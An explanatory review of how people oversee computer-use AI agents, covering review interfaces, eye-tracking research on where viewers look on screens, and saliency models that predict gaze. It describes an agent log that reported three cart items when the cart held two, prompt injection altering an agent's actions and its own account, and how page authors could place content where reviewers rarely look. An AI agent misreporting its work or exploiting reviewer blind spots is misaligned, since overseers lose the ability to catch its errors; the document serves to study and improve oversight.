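# Where human reviewers of computer-use agents look, and what they miss on screen

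## What a reviewer of a computer-use agent sees

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and operating a mouse, keyboard or browser. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft offer such agents, and people use them to book appointments, compare prices, fill in forms and update company records. The agents make mistakes, some of them expensive or irreversible, so these products usually let a person, the reviewer, watch the agent work, approve its actions or check the result afterwards. The reviewer sees the agent's screen, plan, actions and requests for approval through a display called the review interface.

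Reviewers can stop only the actions they notice. Researchers have spent decades recording where people look on photographs, web pages and X-rays, and what they miss, and much of that work is relevant to the newer job of reviewing agents. Few have studied agent reviewers directly, though *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded people's gaze while they oversaw coding agents.

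### One purchase, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday. The agent's AI model requests a screenshot, and the software around it sends one back. The model then returns an action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 742 from the top. The software performs the click and reports back, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a written answer instead of another action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's guide for developers, lists 17 such actions, including typing, scrolling, dragging and waiting.

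The model can also send several actions in one batch, such as clicking on the date field, typing the date and taking a screenshot. Only the last action produces an image, so a record made of screenshots can miss the states in between. Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action, because a single batch can complete a multistep action. Screenshots may also be shrunk before the model receives them, in which case the model has to zoom in to read small print. A reviewer who later enlarges the same shrunken screenshots cannot recover the lost detail.

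*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) also uses museum tickets as an example. It mentions that the purchase can fail because the agent selects the wrong day or because the museum is closed on the day the user named. One might add a donation box that the website ticks in advance and the agent leaves ticked. Each of these shows up, if at all, as a few words or a small mark on one of several pages.

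### Watching, approving, reading afterwards

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. The first two happen before the agent acts. Once it has started, a reviewer can watch it live, approve or reject individual actions as they come up, or read the trace, a record of the agent's steps and screenshots.

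*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that supports all three. A strip on the left of the screen lists the user's sessions. The rest is split in half, with a running text account and a message box on one side and the browser that the agent controls on the other. The museum's website therefore gets less than half the width of the reviewer's display. The browser half animates the agent's upcoming clicks. The text half describes each action under a banner for the current step of the plan, and the banner collapses when the step is finished. The reviewer can pause the agent at any moment or take over the mouse.

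Someone watching live therefore has to follow both the page and a changing description of it, and cannot read both at once. Other agents besides Magentic-UI have the same problem. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine agents from 2024 and 2025 and listed what an interface can show about an agent's activity: the location of the action on the screen, a description of the action, the reasoning behind it, the next step, the overall plan, and whether the last step worked. Only the location is marked on the page itself, while the rest is mostly text beside it.

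Live watching also takes up the time that the agent was meant to save. One person who tried Magentic-UI told Mozannar and colleagues that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". When OpenAI launched its agent Operator in January 2025, users had to supervise it closely on sensitive sites such as email and financial services, in what OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) calls watch mode. In the company's current product, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent keeps working after the user has closed the computer and asks for confirmation in the chat before it makes a booking or a payment.

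Approving single actions takes the reviewer less time, but software has to choose which actions need approval. In Magentic-UI, the developer labels every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the reviewer gets a yes-or-no question. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it goes ahead without one. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", so a second language model judges whether to ask the reviewer. This includes the click that buys the tickets, so the reviewer is asked about the purchase only if the model judges it necessary.

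Microsoft's commercial human supervision feature, still in preview, separates the question from the page even further. The agent sends the reviewer an email which, according to Microsoft, contains the names of the agent, the tool and the person who set the tool up, a link to the run, a deadline, the request itself and a box for typing Yes or No. The published list of fields does not include a screenshot. To see the page, the reviewer must follow the link and open a side panel, which works only if the organisation has switched on detailed activity logs. If nobody replies, the run stays paused and stops at the deadline, which is safer than continuing without an answer. Microsoft warns that a probabilistic model triggers the requests, that it may not trigger one when it should, and that nobody should treat the feature as a fail-safe.

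*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the major platforms independently adopted such confirmations and that approving actions one at a time already shows signs of strain.

The reviewer is left with the trace of the agent's actions. Magentic-UI stores screenshots at regular intervals and puts an icon beside an action that jumps to the matching screenshot. It shows finished steps as summaries until the reviewer expands them. Microsoft's *Monitor computer use* describes a session replay, a series of screenshots with the type, coordinates and time of each action. Administrators can exclude screenshots from these detailed logs, although a basic transcript still keeps them. The detailed logs are deleted after seven days by default.

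Traces contain many steps that a reviewer doesn't need. For *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined the traces of 96 web tasks and marked by hand every step a person would need to check the answer. The agents took an average of 12.26 steps and visited 5.18 pages per task, but only about a quarter of the steps were needed as evidence. The rest were loading, scrolling, dead ends and retries. Those agents ran on 2025 models that solved roughly 40 per cent of the tasks. Newer agents may waste fewer steps, or may do longer tasks and waste more. Shorter records can be incomplete or wrong. For example, a link to a museum's booking page may open without the date the agent selected, and a written summary may not match what the agent did.

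### What the eyes take in

However the interface is arranged, a reviewer sees sharply only in a small area around the point of gaze, about the width of a thumb at arm's length. Vision outside that area is good enough for movement, colour and rough layout, but not for small print. People compensate by moving their eyes. The eye takes in detail during fixations, which are pauses that typically last a few tenths of a second, and makes fast jumps between them called saccades. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of research on how experts read medical images, put the rate at about four saccades a second.

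Nearby items, as well as distance from the point of gaze, limit what a reviewer can make out. A letter that is easy to read alone becomes hard to read between two others, an effect known as crowding, and a date in a calendar grid has neighbours on every side. Researchers call the area in which a person can do a given task during one fixation the useful field of view, and its size changes with the task. For faint nodules in the lung, Wu and Wolfe cite a most effective radius of 3.5 degrees of visual angle. In another experiment they describe, the image appeared for only 0.3 seconds, and detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the point of fixation.

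At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, a radius of 3.5 degrees makes a circle about 7 centimetres across. A 24-inch monitor has the area of nearly forty such circles, so a reviewer would need about ten seconds to cover it, even with perfectly spaced fixations. The agent may well have moved on to the next page by then. This estimate is only illustrative, because looking for lung nodules differs from reading text, and the useful field is probably narrower for small print.

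An eye tracker is a camera, often mounted below the monitor, that estimates many times a second where a person is looking. Software uses those estimates to work out the fixations, their order, and the dwell time, which is the total time the eyes rest on a region. Coverage is the share of a display that has come close enough to the centre of gaze for inspection. Calculating it also requires an assumption about how wide the useful field of view was, so Wu and Wolfe advise caution with any absolute figure for how much of an image someone examined. They put more trust in comparisons, such as a finding that people looked at more of an image under one condition than another.

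An eye tracker records where a reviewer looks but not what the reviewer understands. A reviewer may look at a date while thinking about the price, or notice a red banner without looking straight at it. But asking reviewers where they looked is a poor substitute for eye tracking. In an experiment by Wolfe's group, participants viewed a scene for three seconds and then, on a quarter of the trials, clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. Reviewers of agents probably remember no more than these participants did, so a reviewer who says in good faith that he checked the price may never have looked at it.

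Reviewers shouldn't aim for full coverage either. Experts look at less of an image than beginners because they have learned where things rarely turn up. Wu and Wolfe cite one study in which radiologists searched an average of 26 per cent of the lung tissue in a scan, and that area contained 75 per cent of the nodules. This is an efficient way to search, but a quarter of the nodules were outside the area searched.

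### What "unattended" can mean

A reviewer can miss information because it is not on the screen. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked the agent for every tuna appetiser on a recipe website. In most of the runs that went wrong, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section and only its heading was visible, so even a careful reviewer could not have found the missing recipes in the screenshots. A step folded into its summary and the museum page behind Microsoft's email are also hidden until somebody clicks. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for a related problem, consequential choices in long tasks that never come to the user's attention.

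A reviewer can also miss a region that is on the display because they never look directly at it. For example, they may miss a ticked donation box at the edge of the browser panel because their eyes follow the animated cursor or stay on the text.

A reviewer can also look straight at something on screen and misunderstand it. One participant in the same study had the agent order a pizza with side dishes. The log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two. The participant read the log and believed it. The mistake came from treating the log as the cart's actual contents, not from poor eyesight or carelessness. Radiology researchers classify misses more finely, by how long the eyes stayed on the target.

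Without an eye tracker, the second and third cases are easy to confuse, because in both the reviewer had the evidence on screen and approved anyway. But they need different remedies. A model that predicts gaze can at best identify which visible regions people will skip. It can't help with a page the agent never opened, and it helps little when the reviewer reads a sentence and misjudges it. The question is therefore how well anyone can predict, from a page and a review interface, what the reviewer won't look at, and whether changing the interface can correct it.

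Whether a reviewer notices a problem may depend on where it came from. When an agent picks the wrong Saturday by mistake, the error can appear anywhere on the page, regardless of where reviewers tend to look. But someone who controls part of the page, such as a ticket seller, an advertiser or a stranger posting a comment, can choose the size, place, wording and timing of what appears there. That person may profit when the reviewer overlooks it, and can read the same gaze research as the people who design review interfaces. Miss rates measured on honest mistakes therefore probably understate miss rates under deliberate deception. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang and Chen, 2025) tested agents, people and supervised agents on deceptive designs.

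An outsider of this kind controls the page but not the review interface, though the page can still affect what the reviewer reads there. Anthropic and Microsoft both warn of prompt injection, in which instructions placed in a web page or an image change what the agent does. The agent also writes the account in the text half of the screen, so once it has followed such an instruction, the reviewer cannot count on that account as an independent check on the browser beside it.

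## Where people look on screens

Most of what researchers know about gaze on screens comes from studying people as they look at ordinary web pages, apps and desktop programs. Computer-use agents operate the same kinds of screen, so reviewers probably look at them with habits formed over years of their own use. Some of those habits would draw a reviewer's eyes away from the parts of the screen where a ticket order can go wrong.

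### The pull to the upper left

*UEyes* (Jiang, Leiva and colleagues, 2023) recorded the eye movements of 62 people on 1,980 screenshots, 495 each of web pages, desktop programs, mobile apps and posters. Each participant saw 324 screenshots on a 24-inch monitor, for seven seconds each. They had no task, a setup called free viewing, but were asked to imagine themselves in a matching real-life situation. About ten people viewed each screenshot, so the patterns across the whole collection are much better supported than those for any single screenshot. Jiang and colleagues also trained models on the recordings to predict gaze.

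On all four types of interface in UEyes, people's eyes tended towards the upper left, whereas on photographs they tend towards the centre. Their eyes then usually jumped right or down, and the jumps to the right were longer. Text drew the eyes more than images did. Jiang and colleagues point out that most of the interfaces were in English, which may explain the movement from left to right.

Viewing patterns also differed between types of interface. On web pages, people scanned from left to right in long jumps. On desktop programs, they looked mainly around the top-left corner and just above the centre. On mobile screens, they concentrated on a few elements, ignored others and were less likely to look at anything again. An agent may switch from a browser to a desktop spreadsheet between steps, so the parts of the screen that a reviewer skips may change with the program.

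Some people said they started with the images, others with the text or titles, and some with the middle of the page, particularly when the layout was centred. The recordings also include both people who looked at images first and people who looked at text first.

In *Understanding Visual Saliency in Mobile User Interfaces*, Leiva, Xue and colleagues (2020) measured the bias towards the upper left. They showed 193 screens from Chinese-language phone apps to 30 native Chinese speakers, for 3.5 seconds each and again without a task. The top-left quarter of the screen received 43.3 per cent of the fixations, and the bottom-right quarter received the fewest, 13.1 per cent. At about four fixations a second, a typical viewer looked at the bottom right once or twice before the screen changed, which is enough to notice a picture there but perhaps not a ticked box.

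These percentages don't show whether people look at the upper left out of habit or simply because designers put logos, headings and instructions there. Leiva and colleagues think that people have learned where designers put such things and now look there first. An older experiment supports them. In *High-Cost Banner Blindness*, Burke, Hornof and colleagues asked 12 adults to find a four-letter word among 19 others in a grid. The target appeared equally often in all 24 positions, so participants had no reason to favour one corner. They still found targets in the upper left much faster than targets in the lower right.

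Leiva and colleagues also labelled the parts of each phone screen. Of the fixations that landed on a labelled part, text took 30.9 per cent and images 22.4 per cent. Larger elements did not attract significantly more fixations than smaller ones, nor did brighter colours attract more than darker ones. When a picture contained only a face, people looked at the face, but when it also contained text, they looked closer to the text. Switches, sliders, date pickers, buttons and dialog boxes, which a reviewer has to check, each received less than a tenth of the fixations. These controls are probably rarer than pictures and paragraphs, so the low shares don't prove that people avoid them.

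### F-shaped reading

On pages with a lot of text, the preference for the upper left takes the shape of an F. The usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group (NN/g) identified this pattern in 2006, in a study that had over 300 participants according to its report *How People Read on the Web*. People read across the top of the content, move down a little and read across a shorter stretch, then look down the left side. The F is visible on a heatmap, which colours each part of a page by how much people looked at it. The first lines get more looks than later ones, and the first words of a line get more than the rest.

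Poynter (2004) reported that in eye tracking at news sites, people often looked at only the first couple of words of a headline and spent less than a second on the average headline. Smashing Magazine's *F-Shape Pattern And How Users Read* (2024), a guide for web designers, reports that people spend 80 per cent of their viewing time on the left half of a page.

NN/g later wrote that many people had misinterpreted its finding. The F-shaped pattern appears when the text has little formatting, the reader wants to be quick, and the reader isn't interested enough to read every word. The last two conditions apply to most people on most websites, and may well apply to a reviewer who has already approved dozens of an agent's actions that afternoon.

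People scan differently in other conditions. If a page has clear headings, they may read those and skip the text in between. If they want something specific, such as a price or an address, they look for items with the right shape and skip large blocks of text. When several lines of a list start with the same words, they skip those words. Very motivated readers look at almost everything, but NN/g advises designers not to count on that.

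A reviewer could easily do several of these things when reading an agent's written log. In Magentic-UI, a hurried reviewer might read only the banners for the plan's steps. In a log where every line begins with "Clicked" or "Typed", the reviewer would have to read past the first word to learn which Saturday the agent clicked.

Heatmaps usually combine many viewers' fixations and discard their order, so a heatmap can show an F even if no single viewer's eyes traced one.

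### Ignoring whatever looks like an advertisement

People also skip parts of a screen because of what they assume those parts are. Jan Benway named this habit banner blindness in 1998. According to Usability News, Benway asked participants to find specific information on a web page, and they missed it when it was inside a colourful banner. They missed it most often when the banner was at the top of the page, away from other links. In *Banner Blindness*, Nielsen (2007) reported eye-tracking evidence that users rarely look at display advertisements.

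In a second experiment, Burke and colleagues tracked the eyes of 24 students who were searching for a news headline on pages with two banners. The students looked at a banner in only 11.7 per cent of the trials. They looked at animated banners (13.2 per cent) about as often as still ones (13.0 per cent), and at plain grey rectangles slightly less often (8.8 per cent). Many of these looks were probably accidental, because 70 per cent happened on the first eye movement, and in more than half of those cases the eyes had moved before the banner appeared. Afterwards, the students said they recognised 20.1 per cent of the banners they had been shown and 20.2 per cent of banners they had not. After correcting for guessing, Burke and colleagues found a slight memory for still banners and none for animated ones.

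These students lost nothing by ignoring the banners, because the headline was never inside one and their bonus shrank with every second. *Text Advertising Blindness* describes a harder test, in which twenty-five people searched a travel website about Hawaii for particular facts, some of which were inside text advertisements. They found 82 per cent of the facts in the main content, 52.9 per cent of those in advertisements above it and 36.8 per cent of those in advertisements to its right. They had up to 105 seconds per fact, and every fact was visible on its page without scrolling. Some participants may have missed a fact because they never opened the right page, but that could happen wherever the fact was. Among those who did open it, the right-hand column was on average the last place they looked, whether or not they found the fact.

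Where participants looked first also depended on what they believed a region contained. Of the 25 participants, 24 remembered advertisements on the right, but only 12 remembered any at the top. The others typically described the top region as related links or similar. Although both groups had seen the same page, people who took the top region for content tended to begin their search there, while people who took it for advertising began in the main text.

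People can also mistake an advertisement for something important. Nielsen recalls finding in 1997 that users tended to click on banner ads designed to look like system messages, with fake OK and Cancel buttons.

Banner blindness is only partial. In *Attention Spillovers from News to Ads*, Simonov, Valletti and Veiga (2024) ran a randomised online experiment with eye tracking and found that when people paid more attention to a news article, they also paid more attention to the ads on the same page. They remembered the brands better and were more likely to buy them.

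The main danger for a reviewer is mistaking a genuine notice for an advertisement. For example, a museum might announce a Saturday closure in a coloured strip across the top of its website. A reviewer who takes the strip for a promotion could approve tickets for that Saturday.

### Search pages with an AI summary

Much of this research predates AI-written text on ordinary web pages. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tested whether people keep the same viewing habits when a page opens with such text. In late 2025, they gave 36 people ten search tasks, with no time limit, on copies of Google results pages. Each page had an AI summary above ten ordinary results.

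The heatmap had the usual F shape, but higher on the page, over the summary. Participants spent 59 per cent of their looking time on the summary, 9 per cent on the first ordinary result and 1 per cent on the tenth. When Zhijing Wu and colleagues tested pages without a summary in 2020, participants spent 31 per cent of their looking time on the first result, although the set-up and participants were different. The ordinary results had 2.8 times as many words as the summary, so length doesn't explain the summary's share. Participants spent about 170 milliseconds per word on the summary and 34 on the results.

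They also spent much less time looking at whatever lay below the first screenful. On average, 44 per cent of a page was visible without scrolling, and that part received four times as much looking time as the rest of the page, or about five times as much for the same length of page. Fixations lasted about 232 milliseconds in both parts, so the lower part received less time because people looked at it far less often.

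Being at the top of the page is not enough to attract attention. In a 2010 study of search pages, Buscher, Dumais and Cutrell found that people looked most at the first result, even though advertisements appeared above it. Allawati and colleagues suspect that their participants read the summaries out of interest, and not just because of where they appeared.

Participants did not have to trust the AI summary to read it. Of the 33 who answered written questions, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy and 12 found the summary more trustworthy. Eight mentioned a need to check what the summary said. Similarly, a reviewer who sees an agent's account of what it did next to its browser might spend most of the time on the account without particularly trusting it. Allawati and colleagues had removed the summaries' links to their sources, so the experiment does not show how often people would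 have followed them.

### What a reviewer would skip

If a reviewer watched the museum purchase with these habits, the parts of the page most at risk would be these:

- the lower right, where a website may put the button that completes the order
- the right-hand column, a common place for the order summary with its date and total
- everything below the first screenful, perhaps including the ticked donation box
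- the ends of lines in long text, such as the refund conditions
- anything that resembles an advertisement, including a closure notice

This is harder to apply to a review interface, which has two upper-left corners: one for the whole display and one for the website inside the browser panel. If people favour the upper left of the display, they will look less at the whole website in Magentic-UI, where the browser is on the right. If they favour the upper left of whichever panel they are looking at, they will look less only at the right side of the website. Jiang and colleagues and Leiva and colleagues showed people one interface at a time, so we can't tell from their data which is true.

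Both teams also used still images, whereas a reviewer sees pages load and a cursor move. Researchers disagree about how much movement draws the eye automatically. Burke and colleagues found that people looked at animated banners no more often than still ones. But people had learned to ignore banners, and they may not ignore a cursor that shows what the agent is about to do.

The viewing times were also short. Leiva and colleagues chose 3.5 seconds because earlier work had found that fixations start to diverge after three seconds. Someone who studies a page for half a minute will probably look at more of it, and in a more personal order, so group averages are a weak guide to where any one reviewer looks. For example, warning every reviewer about the lower right would waste the time of someone who starts with pictures and has already looked at one there.

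Where people look also depends on reading direction. English and the Chinese in the phone apps both run from left to right. Arabic runs from right to left, and NN/g found a mirrored F pattern on Arabic pages, so readers probably neglect the left side.

The free viewers in UEyes and the phone study also had nothing to check. A reviewer who knows the tickets must be for Saturday will look for the date wherever it is on the page, and may therefore pay even less attention to the donation box.

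## How saliency models predict gaze, and how accurately

Habits such as the preference for the upper left apply to screens in general. To predict what people will skip on a particular page, such as the museum's checkout, researchers use saliency models. A saliency model takes an image and produces a saliency map, which gives each point a value for how likely people are to look there. Designers use these maps to test layouts without recruiting viewers. The designer of a review interface would care more about the lowest values than the highest, because they mark places a reviewer may never look.

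Early models worked by fixed rules about contrast. Most current ones learn from recordings of where people looked.

### Maps built from contrast

Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur published the best-known early model in 1998. *ViASNet* (2026), a paper about gaze on video advertisements, presents the deep networks that came later as generalisations of it. The model works in five steps:

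1. The program splits the image into maps of brightness, colour and the orientation of edges.
2. It shrinks each map several times, which gives it sharp and coarse copies. Subtracting a coarse copy from a sharp one shows how much each point differs from its surroundings.
3. It strengthens maps that have one or two strong peaks and weakens maps that have many similar ones.
4. It adds the results together into a single saliency map.
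5. To predict an order, it takes the highest point as the first fixation, suppresses the area around it and moves on to the next highest.

On a white checkout page with black text and one orange button, the model gives the button a high saliency value because it is the only patch of strong colour. It gives a small grey tick box a low value. The model can't distinguish a notice from an advertisement, and it doesn't favour the upper left of the screen. On phone screens, people looked no more at bright or large elements than at others, so such a model has little basis for predicting their gaze.

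### Maps learned from recorded gaze

DeepGaze, a family of models that began in 2014, starts from a neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. The network's early layers respond to edges and textures, and its later layers respond to things like faces and lettering. Researchers then train it on recorded fixations. For each image, the network produces a map of where people are likely to look, a program measures how far the map is from where they actually looked, and small adjustments reduce the difference. Over many images, the network learns which of its features predict where people look.

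A saliency model also learns the habits of the people whose gaze was recorded to train it. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) analysed several models and found that the maps of DeepGaze IIE and similar networks depended mainly on distance from the centre of the image. This centre bias suits photographs better than interfaces. *A Deep Learning Framework for Visual Attention Prediction* (2025) applied DeepGaze IIE to news pages and found that it had trouble with distracting images, which the paper attributes to the model's training on photographs.

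UMSI (Unified Model of Saliency and Importance) was trained on posters, infographics and phone screens as well as photographs. It first classifies the type of design, then uses what it has learned about that type. Its training data came from crowd workers who indicated what was important, not from eye trackers. *BubbleView* (Kim, Bylinskii and colleagues, 2017) describes one way to collect such data. Participants see a blurred image and click to reveal small sharp circles, and the clicks form an importance map. Choosing where to click is slower and more deliberate than moving the eyes.

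Jiang and colleagues found that importance maps often marked more of the screen than a viewer could have inspected in seven seconds. These maps could mislead a reviewer about what people read. For example, a map would highlight the refund conditions on a ticket page because they are important, even though people skip them.

Jiang and colleagues therefore retrained UMSI on gaze. They used 1,872 of their UEyes screenshots for training and kept the other 108 for testing. They also built UMSI++, a variant with the same main design but a different training objective that rewards several kinds of agreement with the recorded gaze at once.

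### Five scores

To score a predicted map, researchers compare it with a smooth observed map, which they make by marking each recorded fixation on the image and blurring the marks. In the formulas below, P is the predicted map and Q is the observed map, each scaled so that its values add up to 1, and i runs over the points of the image.

- AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a point people fixated has a higher predicted value than a comparison point, with ties counting half: AUC = Pr(P(fixated) > P(comparison)) + ½ Pr(equal). A random map gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.
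- NSS, normalised scanpath saliency, is the average predicted value at the N fixated points x₁ to x_N, measured in standard deviations (σ) above the map's mean (μ): NSS = (1/N) Σ (P(xₖ) − μ) / σ. A random map gets about 0.
- CC is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two maps: CC = cov(P, Q) / (σ(P) σ(Q)). It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.
- SIM, similarity, is the overlap of the two maps: SIM = Σ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ). It runs from 0 to 1.
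- KL divergence measures how badly P stands in for Q: KL = Σ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ / Pᵢ). Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and there is no upper limit. It grows quickly where people looked and the model had predicted almost nothing.

### Results on interfaces

The table below combines the test on 108 UEyes screenshots with a comparison from *Predicting visual attention in graphic design documents* (2024). For that paper, Chakraborty, Wei and colleagues recorded 41 people looking at 450 web pages for five seconds each, again without a task, and tested models on 58 of them. GBVS is a later contrast model that starts from the same features as Itti and Koch's. AGD-F, Chakraborty and colleagues' own model, predicts separate maps for text, faces, logos, banners and other images, then combines them with information about the page's layout.

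| Test screens | Model | Learned from | AUC | CC | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 108 from UEyes | GBVS | nothing (fixed rules) | 0.756 | 0.314 | 3.916 |
| 108 from UEyes | UMSI as released | importance data | 0.778 | 0.431 | 3.757 |
| 108 from UEyes | UMSI retrained | gaze on interfaces | 0.878 | 0.699 | 2.676 |
| 108 from UEyes | UMSI++ | gaze on interfaces | 0.905 | 0.833 | 1.166 |
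| 58 web pages | Itti | nothing (fixed rules) | 0.710 | 0.367 | 0.840 |
| 58 web pages | DeepGaze II | gaze on photographs | 0.815 | 0.574 | 3.449 |
| 58 web pages | UMSI as released | importance data | 0.757 | 0.444 | 1.335 |
| 58 web pages | AGD-F | gaze on web pages | 0.865 | 0.823 | 0.619 |

Retraining raised UMSI's AUC from 0.778 to 0.878. In other words, the model used to rank the fixated point higher in about 78 of 100 pairs, and afterwards it did so in about 88. Leiva and colleagues saw a similar gain on phone screens. A network trained on photographs reached a CC of 0.621, and the same network reached 0.834 after further training on their phone recordings. The Itti model managed only 0.082. (Leiva and colleagues also give it an AUC of 0.223, far below chance, which is hard to reconcile with a positive correlation, so that figure probably reflects a technical problem.)

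A model also needs training on the type of interface it will be used on. When Jiang and colleagues trained UMSI++ only on phone screens, its AUC on desktop programs fell from 0.890 to 0.803, and when they trained it only on web pages, to 0.813. None of these datasets was built around review interfaces, so a model trained on ordinary screens would probably lose accuracy there as well.

Every model's most common mistake on UEyes was predicting attention where there was none. The models detected text and images well enough, but people looked at only some of them, and often at only a small part of an image. The maps therefore overstated how much of the screen people looked at. A review interface that used such a map to find neglected regions would find too few.

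The order in which a reviewer looks at a page also matters when an agent is about to change it, because the reviewer won't see what they would have looked at next. Models that predict this order do much worse than saliency maps. DeepGaze III predicts each fixation from the image and the previous four fixations, but on UEyes screens it produced clusters of points in one place. Jiang and colleagues improved on it, but judged even the best predicted paths inaccurate.

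Progress since then has been small. *OpenVAM* (Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues, September 2026) presents a single model that handles photographs, product images and interfaces. Its best version reached a CC of 0.739 on UEyes, against 0.731 for SUM, an earlier model of the same general kind. The same version reached 0.926 on one set of photographs, so gaze on interfaces remains harder to predict. A slightly smaller version reached 0.680 on a set of web pages that it had not been trained on.

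OpenVAM also generates a short explanation of which elements draw attention and why, which would be useful in a review interface. However, nobody asked the viewers for their reasons. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the explanations used to train OpenVAM, based on the image and the observed map. An annotator then checked that the objects mentioned were visible and in the right place.

### Asking a general-purpose model

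Vision-language models, such as those inside computer-use agents, take both images and text as input. If these models could predict gaze without special training, an agent could estimate by itself what its reviewer was likely to overlook. In April 2026, Song, Lee and Seo's *UIGaze* tested whether nine vision-language models could predict gaze this way, using all 1,980 UEyes screenshots.

Each model was asked to list 30 to 50 points where people would look, with an intensity for each. The points were blurred into a map and compared with the recorded gaze after one, three and seven seconds of viewing. Each model did this three times per screenshot, with no examples and only one version of the instructions.

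GPT-5.4 did best at seven seconds, with a CC of 0.408, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.344. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 0.144. All nine models did worse on the first second of viewing, where GPT-5.4 dropped to 0.217 and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.227. Song and colleagues think the models pick out what is meaningful on a screen, which is closer to where people look after some exploring than to where they look first. If so, the models would be least useful when a reviewer only glances at a page.

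UI-TARS 1.5, a ByteDance model built to operate interfaces, came last with 0.086. On phone screens, its predictions had no relation to human gaze (−0.008). The model can find the button it needs to press, but this evidently doesn't require predicting where a person would look. An agent's skill at using a screen is therefore no evidence that it can identify what its reviewer has missed.

These results are for models from early 2026 or earlier, and newer models or better instructions may close some of the gap. GPT-5.4 did best on desktop programs (0.506), where the networks trained on UEyes did worst. Combining the two approaches might therefore work better than either alone, though Song and colleagues did not test this.

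### Why the numbers don't line up

GPT-5.4's 0.408 is a CC and the retrained UMSI's 0.878 is an AUC, and Song and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. A useless map gets a CC of 0 but an AUC of 0.5, so the two figures don't show that the trained model is twice as good.

AUC also differs from CC because it depends only on the order of the predicted values, not on how far apart they are. Squaring every value in a map would change its CC but not its AUC. No formula converts one score into the other. In Leiva and colleagues' phone study, the best model had a CC of 0.834 and an AUC of 0.723. On UEyes, UMSI++ had nearly the same CC, 0.833, but an AUC of 0.905.

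Comparing both models by CC is fairer. GPT-5.4 scored 0.408, well below the retrained UMSI's 0.699 and slightly below the 0.431 that UMSI scored before it was trained on any gaze data from interfaces. This comparison is still approximate, because Song and colleagues used all the screenshots and Jiang and colleagues used only 108.

Which of two models is better can depend on the score used. On the 58 web pages, DeepGaze II clearly beat the old Itti model on AUC and CC, but its KL divergence (lower is better) was four times as high. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) analysed eight scores and found that they rank the same models inconsistently. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) explains part of this inconsistency. The best map for each score has a different shape, so a model tuned for one score does badly on another. The paper derived the best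 map for each score from a single model, and these maps differed more from each other than the maps derived from different models for the same score.

The same model can also score differently on the same metric from paper to paper. Hooshanfar and colleagues list UMSI++ on UEyes with a CC of 0.670 and an AUC of 0.830, well below the 0.833 and 0.905 that Jiang and colleagues reported. Different test screenshots or a different way of preparing the maps might explain the gap.

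A saliency model's score means little unless it is compared with that of a simple prediction. Sirotkina used webcam recordings of 2,993 American adults who looked at news images at home. A plain blob in the middle of the frame, the same for every image, had an AUC of 0.715 and beat all six models, including DeepGaze IIE with 0.692. When the comparison points came from gaze on other images, which cancels out the general tendency to look at the centre, the blob fell to 0.502 and the four deep networks scored between 0.534 and 0.543. A map made from the gaze of 256 other people who had seen the same image scored only 0.547. The networks were therefore close to the best score that could be expected from these coarse recordings, but most of their raw score came from predicting that people look at the middle.

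The equivalent baseline for an interface would be a blob in the upper left. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of models on UEyes doesn't include one, so it is unclear how much of UMSI++'s score of 0.905 comes from the particular page and how much from viewers' general habit of looking there.

### Good scores, wrong blind spot

Suppose a ticket page has four regions of equal size. A model predicts how people will divide their gaze among them, and an eye tracker records where they actually look. The figures are invented.

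| Region | Predicted share | Observed share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the exhibition | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Calendar | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Order summary | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Photograph | 0.05 | 0.20 |

SIM adds up the smaller number in each row: 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.85. CC subtracts the average share, 0.25, from every number and compares the differences, which gives 0.065 / √(0.115 × 0.050), or about 0.86. Both would be respectable results on real interfaces. AUC is only 0.60, but no ranking of these four regions could score above 0.625, because people looked at all of them.

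Yet the model wrongly predicts that the photograph is the least viewed region. People looked at it twice as much as at the order summary. A review interface that used this map to warn about the most neglected region would direct the reviewer to the photograph, and the date and the total would stay unchecked.

Suppose a second model predicts 0.25, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.35, correctly ranking the order summary last. Its SIM is again 0.85, but its CC is only 0.48 because it is badly wrong about the description and the photograph. Its KL divergence is better, at 0.08 against the first model's 0.15. Anyone who chose between the two by CC would pick the first model, which is wrong about which region reviewers look at least.

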